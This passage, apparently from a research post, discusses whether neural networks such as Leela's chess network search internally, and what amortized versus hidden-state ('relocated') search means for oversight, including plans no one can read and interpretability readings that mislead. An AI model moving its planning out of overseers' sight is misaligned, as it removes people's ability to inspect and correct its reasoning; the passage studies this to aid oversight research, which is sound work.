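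A test like Cruz's would be more informative. Researchers could choose graphs with two open branches, check whether both are readable in the same thought, and then remove one. If the network searches in superposition, it should no longer find goals on the removed branch but should find goals on the other branch as well as before.

### What it means for oversight

When a model searches in writing, a person can read which plans it considered and why it rejected them. Amortized and relocated search both remove this record, but we should expect different behavior from them in situations unlike the model's training.

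Millidge argues that an amortized system's performance in a new situation is limited by how well its network generalizes from training. Its behaviour should therefore stay close to what it did before, and tests on familiar cases should be fairly informative. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find solutions that look nothing like its earlier behaviour. If a model moves its search into hidden states, it could make a plan that appears nowhere in its training data, and nobody could read the steps that produced it.

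This makes relocated search the more worrying of the two, but the limits of amortized search don't make it safe. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer played well in positions it had never seen, so the situations close enough to training for an amortized system to handle can include many that weren't in its data. An amortized system may also have learned harmful plans from that data. And when it fails in a new situation, it may still act competently on a preference that no longer fits, as Leela's network does when it passes up a checkmate to play safe.

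How much a model can search internally also depends on its design. Leela's network has 15 layers and seems able to look ahead about seven moves at most. Continuous thoughts and looped layers allow many more sequential steps, and so more search that nobody can read, though a model may make little use of the extra steps, as Huginn did.

Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models as searching among possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning as training the successful chains back into the model. This should move part of the search into training, since the model becomes more likely to start with a chain that works. Leela's chess network suggests that training on the results of a search can also teach a network to look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues caution that their findings on Leela don't allow immediate conclusions about language models, which may have less use for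 look-ahead than a chess player does.

Finding a search inside a model would help an overseer only if the model acts on the search's result. In a forgotten puzzle, someone who read the middle layers would see the winning move and wrongly expect the network to play it.
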